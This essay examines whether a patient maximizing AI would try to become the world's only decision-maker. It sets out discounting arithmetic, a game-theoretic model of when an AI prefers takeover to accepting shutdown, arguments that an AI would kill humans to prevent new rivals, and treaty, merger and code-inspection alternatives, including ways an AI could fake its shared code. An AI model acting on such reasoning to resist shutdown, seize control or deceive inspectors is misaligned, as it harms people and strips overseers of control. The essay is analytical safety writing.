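# Would a patient AI try to become the only decision-maker? Removing rivals as a security goal

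## Patient agents, rivals and singletons

Some writers on the long-term risks of AI argue that a very capable AI that values the far future as much as the present would lose a great deal if a competitor stopped it, even a competitor that appeared centuries from now. They conclude that it would put a very high value on becoming the world's only decision-maker, with no competing AI project left to threaten it. Critics answer that rivals would rather make a deal, that nobody could win or keep that kind of control, or that real AI systems are not much like the agent in the argument.

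### Maximizers

That agent is an idealization called a maximizer, which always picks the option with the highest expected total of whatever it values. To calculate an option's expected total, it multiplies the value of each possible outcome by the outcome's probability and adds up the products.

A patient AI's goals can be trivial. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines AIs whose only final goal, the thing they pursue for its own sake, is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate digits of pi indefinitely, or make as many paperclips as possible. He argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, if intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Such simple goals are useful in theory because they leave few other explanations for the agent's conduct. A paperclip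 maximizer has no pride or love of power, so if it moves against a rival, it does so because it expects this to lead to more paperclips.

### Discounting

A maximizer's concern about a threat centuries away depends on its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which it multiplies value for each period of delay. With a factor of 0.95 per year, a paperclip made next year counts for 0.95 of a paperclip made today, and one made in fifty years counts for about 0.08. Economists more often quote a discount rate. A rate of *r* per year corresponds to a factor of 1/(1 + *r*), so a low rate means a factor close to 1.

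Suppose an agent will receive one unit of value at the end of every year, forever. The stream's present value, meaning what it is worth to the agent now, is 1/*r*.

| Discount rate | Discount factor | Present value of 1 unit a year forever | Time in which half of that value arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.952 | 20 | about 14 years |
| 1% | 0.990 | 100 | about 70 years |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 1,000 | about 690 years |

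If a rival will shut the agent down in exactly a hundred years, the agent loses all the value it would have had after that. At a discount rate of 5%, this loss is about 0.15 of a unit out of 20, so the agent can almost ignore the rival. At 0.1%, it is about 905 units out of 1,000.

A patient agent has a discount factor of 1 or very close to it. An agent whose factor is exactly 1 does not discount future rewards at all. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2006) writes in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that an agent with a factor of 0.95 per step will not plan further than about 10 to 20 steps ahead.

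### Sums that never end

At a factor of exactly 1, the formula fails because it divides by zero. One unit a year forever adds up to infinity, and so do two units a year. Ord (2025) points out in *Evaluating the Infinite* that ordinary infinity comes in only one positive size, so the two streams tie. Probabilities don't break the tie, because a 50% chance of an infinite total still has an infinite expected value. This is a problem for the argument that patience makes an agent fear its rivals, because if a 99% chance and a 1% chance of surviving forever are both worth infinity, the agent has no reason to make itself safer.

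Theorists of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards, met this problem decades ago. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) trace the main solutions in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*. In 1960 Ronald Howard compared plans by their long-run average reward, a method still in use. This is the value that the total reward over the first *T* periods, divided by *T*, approaches as *T* grows. By this measure, two units a year beats one, and a 99% chance of one unit a year forever (average 0.99) beats a 1% chance (average 0.01). *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) handles the undiscounted case through plans with the best long-run average. In one of its worked examples, such plans tend to avoid a terminal state, from which the agent can reach nothing else.

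*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) objects that averaging makes anything temporary irrelevant. A plan that yields nothing for a million years and then one unit a year has the same long-run average as a plan that yields one unit a year from the start. A finer criterion, called bias, can separate the two. It adds up how far each plan's yield is above or below the shared average over time, and the plan that starts late ends up a million units behind. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) develops a method for finding plans that come close to the best by this standard.

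In 1962, David Blackwell instead kept the discount factor and looked for plans that remain optimal for every factor sufficiently close to 1. He proved that such plans exist whenever the model has finitely many states and actions. This result makes it reasonable to group agents that do not discount with agents that hardly discount, at least in small models.

Another solution is to assume that the process ends. A fixed lifespan makes the total finite, but stretching the lifespan toward infinity can lead to absurd choices. Hutter describes an agent that may collect a single reward at any step, worth 1/2 at step 2, 9/10 at step 10, 99/100 at step 100 and so on. The agent should wait until the last step if its lifespan is known, but if its lifespan is endless, it waits forever and gets nothing.

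Suppose an agent does not discount future reward, but each year there is a 1% chance that everything stops for good. Dewanto and Gallagher explain that the agent's expected total reward then equals the discounted total of an immortal agent with a discount factor of 0.99. Their examples of such random endings include engine failure and somebody switching off a robot. An agent's hazard rate is its chance per year of permanently losing everything it is working for. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) shows that the matching discount factor climbs toward 1 as the hazard rate falls toward zero.

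An agent may act short-sightedly because it cares less about later value, or because it cares just as much but expects not to be around to produce it. The difference matters here because an agent can act to reduce the danger it faces. Dewanto and Gallagher caution that a constant discount factor may misrepresent cases where the chance of ending depends on what the agent does, and an agent that can act against its rivals is one of those cases.

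Ord offers a newer approach that doesn't rely on averages or endings. He uses the hyperreals, an extension of the real numbers with many distinct infinite values, so that 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals an infinite number ω and 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals exactly 2ω. Some sums, such as 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, still have no settled value, because the answer depends on an arbitrary choice in how one constructs the numbers. A steady stream does have a settled value. If an agent produces one unit a year, it loses 10 units by halting production for ten years. If the halt raises its chance of keeping the stream forever by one percentage point, it gains ω/100, which is larger than any finite number. Long-run averages lead to much the same conclusion, because the halt doesn't lower them.

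Perhaps no physical agent faces an endless sum. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives his estimate that the matter and energy within reach could eventually support at least about 10^85 computational operations. Although this is a lower bound, a finite stock of resources would make the total finite too. The argument should not rest entirely on infinity, because a very large finite total would support most of the same reasoning.

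### Singletons

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines his term "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It also has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

Many things could fit this description. Bostrom mentions a friendly superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a moral code that enforces itself. Followers of such a code might have to favor one another over outsiders. Once enough agents follow it and can detect who cheats, the remaining agents do better by joining, so the code may spread to everyone. If it is detailed enough to coordinate behavior across the whole of society, it counts as a singleton, although nobody is in charge.

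A singleton could contain many kinds of independent agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does, without running everything itself. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that people hardly noticed it. At the other extreme, LessWrong's wiki entry *Singleton* notes that a singleton might destroy the civilization in which it arose.

A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach. Many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, and he suggested that surveillance and other security technologies might make one permanently stable.

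Bostrom's use of "singleton" has shifted over the years. In *The Superintelligent Will*, a "superintelligent singleton" is an agent that faces no significant intelligent rivals or opposition and can therefore set global policy alone. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) also describes a singleton as a regime that has solved the major global problems of coordination and bargaining, and distinguishes this from a small group capturing the future. Rivals who bound themselves by a fully reliable agreement could all survive and still form a singleton in the 2017 sense. An AI might therefore want to live in a singleton without needing to be its sole ruler.

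### Decisive strategic advantage

To take control by itself, an AI would need what Bostrom's 2014 book calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other areas large enough for its holder to take control of the world. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Koichi Takahashi (2023) proposes a stricter test that requires the holder to have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents.

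A decisive strategic advantage depends on the strength of the opposition. The EA Forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. An AI that could destroy civilization but would perish in the attempt does not have a decisive strategic advantage.

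The advantage is a capability that its holder might never use, so having it is also different from having a singleton, which is a state of the world. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) describes one way the first could lead to the second. An agency with a decisive lead from a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of molecules) could stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies that its own security required. This could make permanent a lead that would otherwise shrink as others copied the breakthrough.

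### Who counts as a rival

A rival is any other agent or project that could later stop or displace the AI. The obvious case is a finished AI of similar power, but a government that could seize the AI's hardware or shut it down is also a rival. So is an unfinished AI project, because an agent that looks centuries ahead has to consider what the project may become.

Even if only one AI exists, people count as possible rivals to it if they have the knowledge and equipment to build another. In the 2012 paper, Bostrom writes that a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi would in many situations have reason to "eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal system", and adds in a footnote that human beings might be among those threats. This is why the argument alarms people who have no stake in contests between machines.

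The hardest case is the agent's own copies and successors. An exact copy that also wants paperclips, and does not care which machine makes them, is an ally. Bostrom remarks that software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular body, and that the continuity of its goals matters more. But a copy could acquire different goals through error, tampering or later learning, and a more capable successor might have different goals from the start. Either could then displace the original. Destroying every outside competitor would not prevent this, which is one reason the word "internal" matters in the definition of a singleton.

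An agent can free itself of a rival in three broad ways. It can remove the rival, which might mean killing people but might also mean wiping a program, confiscating computer chips or keeping a competitor permanently behind. It can bind the rival with an agreement that neither side can break. Or it can merge with the rival, so that a single agent pursues some mixture of the two goals. All three reduce the danger from that rival, but they differ in the resources they require, how likely they are to fail, and how much of the future the AI has to give up.

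An agent that gives full weight to the far future has strong reason to want its rivals' threat gone, which follows almost directly from the arithmetic of discounting. It does not follow from patience alone that a capable maximizer would choose removal over agreement or merger, that it would succeed, or that it would deal with rivals before gathering the resources its goal requires. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that strategic considerations complicate the reasoning of a superintelligence that may have powerful peers, in ways nobody yet fully understood. Even a firm answer about maximizers would leave open whether the AI systems people build will reason like one.

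## The case for removing every rival

An attack on a rival costs something and may fail. Supporters of the argument think a patient agent would gain so much from success that the cost and the danger would hardly count. Bostrom and several later writers have each contributed parts of the case, which rests on four premises:

1. The agent does not discount future value.
2. For as long as a rival exists, it adds a yearly risk that the agent will lose everything.
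3. Removing the rival ends that risk for good.
4. The agent pays the cost of removal only once.

If all four are true, the agent has to weigh a one-time sacrifice against a danger that returns every year. Over a long enough future, even a small yearly danger makes ruin nearly certain, so the agent should be willing to give up a great deal, or try a plan that is unlikely to work, to end it.

### The value of a steady flow

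Suppose the agent produces one unit of value a year for as long as it survives. Let *d* be its discount rate, which was *r* in the earlier formula for an endless stream. Now *r* is the rival hazard, the chance per year that a rival destroys everything the agent is working for. The background hazard *b* is the chance per year that something else does, such as a natural disaster or the agent's own mistake.

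If these chances stay constant, the agent is still producing after *t* years with a probability of e^(−(*r* + *b*)*t*), where e is about 2.718. It also multiplies whatever it produces then by e^(−*dt*), because of discounting. The product of the two is e^(−(*d* + *r* + *b*)*t*), and adding this up over all future years gives the value of the whole flow:

*V* = 1/(*d* + *r* + *b*)

The formula divides by the sum of the three rates. If the agent permanently removes the rival, *r* drops out and the flow is worth 1/(*d* + *b*). Sole control is therefore worth 1 + *r*/(*d* + *b*) times as much as coexistence.

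The table uses a rival hazard of 1% a year and a background hazard of 0.001% a year, or one chance in 100,000.

| Discount rate | Value of coexistence | Value of sole control | Ratio | Odds of success at which an attack breaks even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 16.7 | 20.0 | 1.2 | 83% |
| 1% | 50.0 | 99.9 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 90.8 | 990 | 11 | 9% |
| 0 | 99.9 | 100,000 | about 1,000 | 0.1% |

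The last column assumes that the attacker loses nothing if the attack succeeds and everything if it fails. An agent with a discount rate of 5% should turn down an attack with an 80% chance of success, while an agent that doesn't discount should accept one with a 0.2% chance.

A patient agent has reason to attack its rival even if the attack will probably fail, because it has little to lose compared with what it could gain. With a 1% chance of ruin every year, it can expect to last about 100 years. If it removes the rival, it can expect to last about 100,000 years. If the attack fails, it loses only the 100 years it could have expected anyway.

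By the same figures, an agent with a discount rate of 5% should give up at most 3.3 years' worth of production for an attack that was certain to work. The limit rises to 99,900 years' worth if the rate is zero.

### What makes the result so extreme

The ratio of 1,000 depends on *d* and *b* both being tiny compared with *r*. A discount rate of 0.1% lowers it to 11, and so would a background hazard of 0.1% if the agent did not discount at all.

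The case also depends on the rivalry lasting forever. Suppose instead that the rival hazard is 1% a year for a century and then disappears, perhaps because the rival has lost interest or the two sides have found a way to live together. The agent has about a 37% chance of surviving the century, after which it is as safe as a sole ruler. Coexistence is now worth about 36,800 units instead of 100, so an attack is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 37%. The agent no longer gains from attacks that are unlikely to succeed, even though it is just as patient as before and faces the same danger today.

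Another assumption is that value adds up without limit. An agent that wanted a hundred years of paperclips and nothing afterwards would need a 63% chance of success, even if it valued all hundred years equally. A long horizon makes a low chance acceptable only if the agent cares about the total it could produce over all that time.

The model understates the appeal of attacking because it gives the agent the same yearly output whether or not the rival exists, so security is the only benefit of removal. If the rival held half the resources and the agent could take them, the agent with a 5% discount rate would need only a 42% chance of success, rather than 83%, to justify an attack. Output might also grow. *Superintelligence 8* reports Bostrom's view that a patient singleton, free of opponents and careful about risks to its survival, could take over much of the accessible universe with no more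 than human intelligence. This would raise the value of sole control, though a rival at peace with the agent might leave it room to grow too.

### Saklakov's model of shutdown and takeover

Denis Saklakov worked out a similar comparison for one AI and the people who can switch it off in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (January 2026). The AI earns a reward of 1 at each time step while it runs, and at each step people shut it down permanently with probability *p*. The AI can instead take over, which always succeeds, carries a one-time penalty of *C* and permanently removes the risk of shutdown. The AI earns no reward during the step it spends taking over.

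If the AI never takes over, its expected discounted reward is 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)), where γ is its discount factor. This is the discrete-time hazard-rate formula with no background hazard. If the AI takes over immediately, it gets γ/(1 − γ) − *C*. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a shutdown risk of 1% per step, staying under human control is worth 50.25 and taking over is worth 99 − *C*. The AI therefore does better by taking over if *C* is below the critical cost of 48.75 steps' worth of reward.

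For an AI with a discount factor of 0.9 and a shutdown risk of 10%, the critical cost falls to about 3.7 steps. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a risk of 50%, the critical cost is negative. This AI would not take over even at zero cost, because it discounts later rewards too heavily to give up the reward from the current step.

Saklakov also derives a critical discount factor, above which an AI prefers takeover. If takeover is certain to work and the AI gives up only one step's reward, the threshold is (1 − √*p*)/(1 − *p*), or about 0.91 at a shutdown risk of 1%. If each step is a year, a factor of 0.91 means a discount rate of 10%, twice the highest rate in the table above. An AI therefore does not have to be patient to prefer takeover under these conditions.

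Patience matters much more when the cost of takeover is high. At a shutdown risk of 1%, raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the critical cost from 48.75 to about 908 steps, and a factor of 0.9999 raises it to about 9,900. The critical cost grows without limit as the factor approaches 1. Saklakov also uses the theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* to make a broader claim about misaligned AI, but these thresholds follow from the arithmetic alone.

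Saklakov assumes that a takeover would certainly succeed, to keep the analysis simple, and describes an AI strong enough to overpower people reliably. If a failed takeover meant total loss, the AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would need more than a 51% chance of success, even if the attempt didn't require giving up any reward. If it required giving up 20 steps' reward, the AI would need a 71% chance. This AI would therefore give up at most 48.75 steps' reward for a certain takeover, and less for an uncertain one.

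Certainty also removes any reason to wait. Saklakov acknowledges that the analysis would be more complicated if the AI's chances improved, or its costs fell, as it became more capable. This matters a lot for a patient agent. Suppose the agent in the table that does not discount has a 1% chance of beating its rival today but will have a 50% chance in ten years. It has about a 90% chance of surviving the wait, so waiting gives it about a 45% chance of ending up in sole control. It should wait, even though 1% is ten times its break-even chance. An agent like this should gamble on such a low chance only if it expects no better opportunity.

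In the second half of the paper, people can also choose whether to trust the AI or try to shut it down first, while the AI can cooperate or fight. People do best if they trust an AI that cooperates, because they keep its benefits, and worst if they trust an AI that fights. Each side knows the other's incentives. Saklakov concludes that if the AI would lose nothing by taking over, peace is unstable, because people will expect an attack and try to shut the AI down first. Peace can last if the AI would be worse off after a takeover. According to Saklakov, this is true of an AI aligned with human values, because it would count harming people as an enormous loss.

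Saklakov holds the shutdown risk fixed but notes that an AI expecting an attack would have more reason to strike. Suppose people become nervous enough to raise the risk of shutdown from 1% to 50% per step. Under his formula, the critical cost, below which striking is worthwhile, would rise from 48.75 to about 97 for an AI with a discount factor of 0.99. People's fear of the AI would therefore make it more likely to strike, and so make the fear more justified. The game doesn't let either side make a binding promise, which may be its most important omission.

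### When the rival is another AI

Saklakov leaves competition among several AIs as an open problem. He suggests that two misaligned AIs might work together against people, or that one might attack people first to get ahead of the other. He conjectures that a single AI with something to gain from taking over could destabilize the whole system, but he does not prove this.

Even without a full theory, a rival AI clearly differs from the people in Saklakov's game. Those people want the AI to keep running if they can trust it, because it is useful to them. A rival AI may have no such interest, and it stands to gain from taking over itself. Peace would last only if both AIs expected to lose by fighting.

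Two rivals also cannot both be certain of winning, and if they are equals, each has at best a 50% chance. Suppose the only downside of fighting is the chance of losing, and the rival poses a 1% risk per step. An AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would narrowly refuse to fight, because it would need a 51% chance of winning. With a discount factor of 0.999, it would need only a 9% chance. Patience could therefore decide whether an AI fights an equal, at least if its only options are to fight or live with the danger.

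The number of rivals matters too. If the 1% rival hazard for the agent that does not discount comes from ten rivals contributing 0.1% each, removing one raises the value of the agent's future from about 100 units to 111. It should therefore attack that one alone only if its chance of success is above 90%. Almost all of the benefit comes from removing the last rival, which raises the value from 990 units to 100,000, so a 1% chance of success is enough once the other nine are gone.

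This is why the argument is about removing every rival, not just the most dangerous one. Having to remove them all also makes the project harder than the bottom row of the table suggests. If the agent had to fight the ten rivals one after another, and any defeat meant total loss, a 50% chance of winning each fight would give it only a roughly 0.1% chance of winning all ten. The agent also cannot stop at existing rivals, because new ones could bring the danger back.

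### People as makers of rivals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that an AI would have to worry about new rivals because humans could build them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. His first reason for expecting it to kill them is that it could use the energy in the biosphere and the Sun for something else. His second is security, because even if people stood no chance against a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), they could build another one that threatened the first.

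Soares considers two ways the AI might leave people alive. It could make all its infrastructure strong enough to withstand whatever superintelligence people built next. Or it could monitor people closely enough to catch every attempt to build one, even as they tried to evade the monitoring. He thinks killing them would be easier than either, and sees no reason for the AI to leave "clever antagonists" at its rear.

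In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to the danger of extinction from AI, Rob Bensinger, Soares, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2025) also argue this under the heading "Competition for control". They write that if a superintelligence had an easy way to eliminate all its rivals and "never have to worry about them again", it would probably take it. They list this alongside the AI's demand for resources and the side effects of very rapid industrial growth, such as waste heat.

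In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against giving absolute power to a mind that might kill its neighbors or keep any from coming into existence. Preventing future neighbors would also prevent future rivals, although their main concern there is an AI's hunger for resources.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to win easily. If victory takes little effort and is nearly certain, even an AI that discounted the future at several percent a year would have reason to strike, so their argument doesn't depend on extreme patience or long odds. The bottom row of the table describes a different case, an agent willing to risk everything on a tiny chance. Someone could accept either argument and reject the other.

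In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom give a more direct reason for an AI to see people as a threat. People would not want it to use their resources for its own purposes, so they might get in its way even if they never built another AI. Muehlhauser and Bostrom call this "a threat to be mitigated however possible", though mitigating it need not mean killing people.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks a powerful AI could keep people from interfering with very few resources. In a comment below *But why would the AI kill us?*, he estimates that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humanity. Another commenter adds that several superintelligent police for every human would not need much compared with what it takes to keep the humans alive.

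The hazard-rate formula helps to show that this dispute is about whether the small risk people pose comes once or every year, which makes an enormous difference to a patient agent. Suppose the agent does not discount and expects 100,000 years of production. If guarding people takes a trillionth of its resources and leaves a one-in-a-billion chance, over its whole future, that they ruin everything, the agent loses less than an hour's production in total. If the guards are slightly worse, and people have a one-in-a-million chance each year of building a rival that wins, its expected production falls by 9%, to about 91,000 years.

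Christiano's estimate is for a powerful AI, and I would not expect it to hold for one that had only just gained the upper hand. He acknowledges that a weak AI might struggle to ensure people were no threat without killing them. He also thinks AIs fighting each other might seize resources that people need to live, because a few days' advantage could decide the war. Soares replied that he expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly enough to keep such fights short.

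### The American nuclear monopoly

In his 2014 book, Bostrom considers why human powers haven't tried harder to get sole control if it is so valuable. His example is the United States, which had nuclear weapons in 1945, four years before the Soviet Union first tested one. Bostrom argues that during those years the Americans may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one. They could have built up their arsenal and threatened to destroy the industry behind any other country's nuclear program. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a first strike.

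The United States did not do it, and Bostrom lists several things that might hold back a human organization in that position. One is that people and states rarely value resources in proportion to their amount. A person will not usually bet everything she owns on a 50% chance of doubling it, and a state will not usually risk all its territory for a 10% chance of ten times as much. Both bets break even on average, so a maximizer would be indifferent to them. If the odds were slightly better, the maximizer would accept, but most people and governments still would not.

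People also follow rules other than maximizing. They settle for a good enough result, refuse to do certain things whatever the benefits, or act as they think someone in their role should. They are also often unsure what would happen after they seized power. Successful revolutions frequently fail to deliver what their leaders promised, which makes such a drastic and irreversible step less appealing. A superintelligence might have a clearer idea of the consequences.

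Those who join a group to remove its rivals also risk being removed by their own allies. Bostrom imagines a group of a hundred people in which sixty could take power and exclude the rest. Thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the other twenty-five, and twenty of those could exclude the remaining fifteen. Anyone in the original hundred therefore has reason to uphold the rules that stop this from starting. A single unified AI agent would not have this problem, but an AI made up of many copies might if the copies' goals drifted apart.

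Finally, nuclear conquest would have killed an appalling number of people, cost a huge amount of money and been a grave moral wrong. Bostrom points out that better technology could reduce both the harm and the expense. He imagines a country that could safely disarm all others at the press of a button, without injuring anyone, or persuade their populations to lay down their arms.

Bostrom concludes that a superintelligent power with a large enough lead would be more likely than a human one to use that lead to form a singleton. *Dialogue Review*, a magazine that retold the argument in 2018, called such a system "far more likely" to choose a risky course. Bostrom is more careful about risk, saying that an AI's preferences *need not* have the limits that human preferences have. His list shows that the usual obstacles could be missing, but not how often they would be. An AI whose makers had given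 it firm rules against seizing power would still face at least one of these obstacles.

Readers also disputed the history in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter. One, Joshua Fox, thought the United States might have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly making more. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it and might have led Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe.

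If that reader is right, American restraint needs no explanation, because the United States had no decisive advantage to give up. A third reader replied that a country and an AI could still differ in their attitudes to risk. A country would probably not try to take over the world if it had a 50% chance of ruling it and a 50% chance of being destroyed, but an AI that cared about everything it could ever reach in space might.

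In 1946 the United States proposed a peaceful way to prevent nuclear rivals, the Baruch Plan. It would have given up its monopoly, and an international agency under the United Nations would have controlled nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium. The permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that no great power could block its own punishment for breaking the agreement. Stalin rejected the plan because he saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies.

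## The case for settling with rivals

Besides attacking its rival or living with the danger, the agent could offer a deal. In the earlier figures, an agent that does not discount future value expected 100 units of value from coexistence and 100,000 from sole control. If it fights an equal, its 50% chance of sole control is worth 50,000 units, minus its losses in the war. A treaty that permanently ended the danger would still be worth 50,000 units if the agent gave up half its production, and both sides would avoid the losses of a war.

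### The bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, since war destroys things that both sides want. Whatever the outcome of a war, both sides would have done better to agree on it in advance and avoid the destruction.

Suppose A and B want the same prize, worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.7, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. War is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to A and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to B. A prefers any share above 0.6 to war and B prefers any share above 0.2, so both would do better with a division that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8.

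Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. If A wins with probability *p*, and war costs A *c*₁ and B *c*₂, the range runs from *p* − *c*₁ to *p* + *c*₂, so its width is the total cost of the war.

Fearon assumes that there is a true probability that each side would win, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide the prize. A maximizer that values resources in proportion to their amount only just meets the second assumption, because it is indifferent to a bet that breaks even on average. It therefore prefers the deal if settling avoids even a small loss from war.

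A cautious human leader would also give something up to avoid the gamble of war, which widens the range of acceptable settlements. Maximizers lack this extra reason to settle. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* similarly argues that groups with linear preferences, which value each unit of resources as much as the last, are much less likely to find trades that benefit both. By settling, maximizers would still save more than the resources they would lose in battle. Bostrom notes that arms races consume a lot of resources even when they don't end in war, and that a race to colonize space could use up much of what the racers wanted.

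Matter and energy are easy to divide. Rivals can draw lots for things that are hard to divide, as Fearon reports that Mafia families have done with construction contracts. He finds two reasons why rational states fight that are more serious than the problem of division. A state may have reason to hide or exaggerate its strength or resolve, or it may expect its rival to break the deal later. The case for settlement between AIs depends on their handling both problems better than states do.

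### Reading a rival's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that players could escape the dilemma by submitting programs that can read each other's code. Each program cooperates only if the other's code is identical to its own. Neither player gains by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then betray them.

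Requiring identical code is fragile, because a program that behaves the same but is written differently fails the test. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, build on a sturdier design by Caspar Oesterheld. His program cooperates unconditionally with some small probability. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and does the same. The small chance of cooperating unconditionally stops the two programs from simulating each other forever.

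The early practical results were poor. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open tournament in 2013 in which programs received each other's code. The top three ignored the code and played at random. Language models have since made such code much easier to read. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about these programs, and models wrote programs that analyzed an opponent's code and adapted to it. A program for a simple game is still far easier to understand than a whole AI.

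### Revealing secrets on conditions

Secrets can cause a war even when both sides are rational. Suppose B is either strong, with a 60% chance of winning, or weak, with a 20% chance, and war again reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong B would accept half the prize, and a weak B would accept a tenth. If A thinks there is an 80% chance that B is weak, offering a tenth gives A an expected 0.78, while offering half gives it only 0.5. A makes the low offer, and if B is strong, they fight.

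B could prevent this by proving its strength, but the proof might also expose a weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a country that could let in a rival's inspectors, who would also discover a weak point that the rival could attack. The country may be better off keeping them out, even though this sometimes leads to a war that both sides would rather avoid.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure, in which an agent binds itself to reveal its secrets only to a counterpart that has bound itself to reveal its own and to carry out the agreed deal. They prove that agents with this ability can reach any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it could secure if the others punished it. Each agent's best choice is to stick to the arrangement as long as the others do. The possible outcomes include settlements in which no agent could do better without another doing worse.

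In one version, each AI puts a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies read each other's full code and report only the terms of the deal. If a copy tries to send out a secret that another agent has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no current AI system or human institution has the transparency and ability to commit that their theorem requires.

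### Merging

Wei Dai (2008) proposed in a mailing-list post, *trade or merge?*, that two AIs could go beyond trading and build a third AI to maximize a weighted average of their goals. They would hand over all their information and assets to it. Each of the original AIs would need to check the new one only once, during its construction, which Dai thought much easier than establishing what code an existing AI runs. AIs that only traded would have to keep negotiating and enforcing contracts.

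The LessWrong wiki page *value handshakes* quotes an example from the writer Scott Alexander. An AI from Earth wants paperclips and an alien AI wants thumbtacks. Both know that the Earth AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they rewrite themselves as one AI that makes the two products in a 60–40 mix. Merging has advantages over dividing the universe because the merged AI can use each resource for whichever product it suits better and can present a united front to any third party.

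The AIs would have to choose the formula for their successor's goal carefully. Suppose a ton of metal makes equal numbers of paperclips or thumbtacks. A successor that maximizes 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks will make only paperclips, because each one adds more to the total. One that maximizes paperclips^0.6 × thumbtacks^0.4 will put 60% of the metal into paperclips and the rest into thumbtacks. The AIs could also draw lots, with a 60% chance of a successor that makes only paperclips and a 40% chance of one that makes only thumbtacks. Before the draw, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer would each value the lottery as highly as the 60/40 split.

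Disagreement about facts makes merging harder. The economist John Harsanyi proved that an efficient agent acting for parties with the same beliefs maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their goals. Critch and Russell (2017) prove in *Servant of Many Masters* that when the parties' beliefs differ, an efficient agent must instead shift the weights toward the party whose beliefs better predict what the agent observes.

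For example, suppose A starts with 60% of the weight and B with 40%. A thinks some event is 90% likely and B thinks it is 50% likely. If the event happens, A's weight rises to about 73%. If it doesn't, A's weight falls to about 23%. Both accept these terms because each trusts its own predictions, but a party that is confidently wrong could lose almost all its influence.

### A singleton without a victor

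A merged agent that no outsider can threaten is a singleton, and so is a treaty organization with enough control to stop any challenge. Dai suggests that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. An AI could therefore get the security it wants without removing its rivals, but it would have to share the future with them.

For the agent that does not discount, a treaty has to be extraordinarily reliable to compete with removing the rival, because even a small risk of a breach matters. Suppose the agent gives up half its production, and each year there is a 0.01% chance that its rival breaks the treaty and destroys everything. The agent can then expect about 4,500 units instead of 50,000. An attack that used no resources and had a 5% chance of success would be worth more.

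A settlement among AIs might also do nothing for people. If people took no part in it, the merged agent would have the same reason as any other agent to stop them from building a rival.

### Is this the code that runs?

DiGiovanni and Clifton recognize that an AI would have to show that its behavior follows the code it has shared. It might share one program and run another. Inspecting its hardware could expose that trick, but not a second copy hidden elsewhere. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* adds that an AI could secretly change something in its environment before opening itself to inspection.

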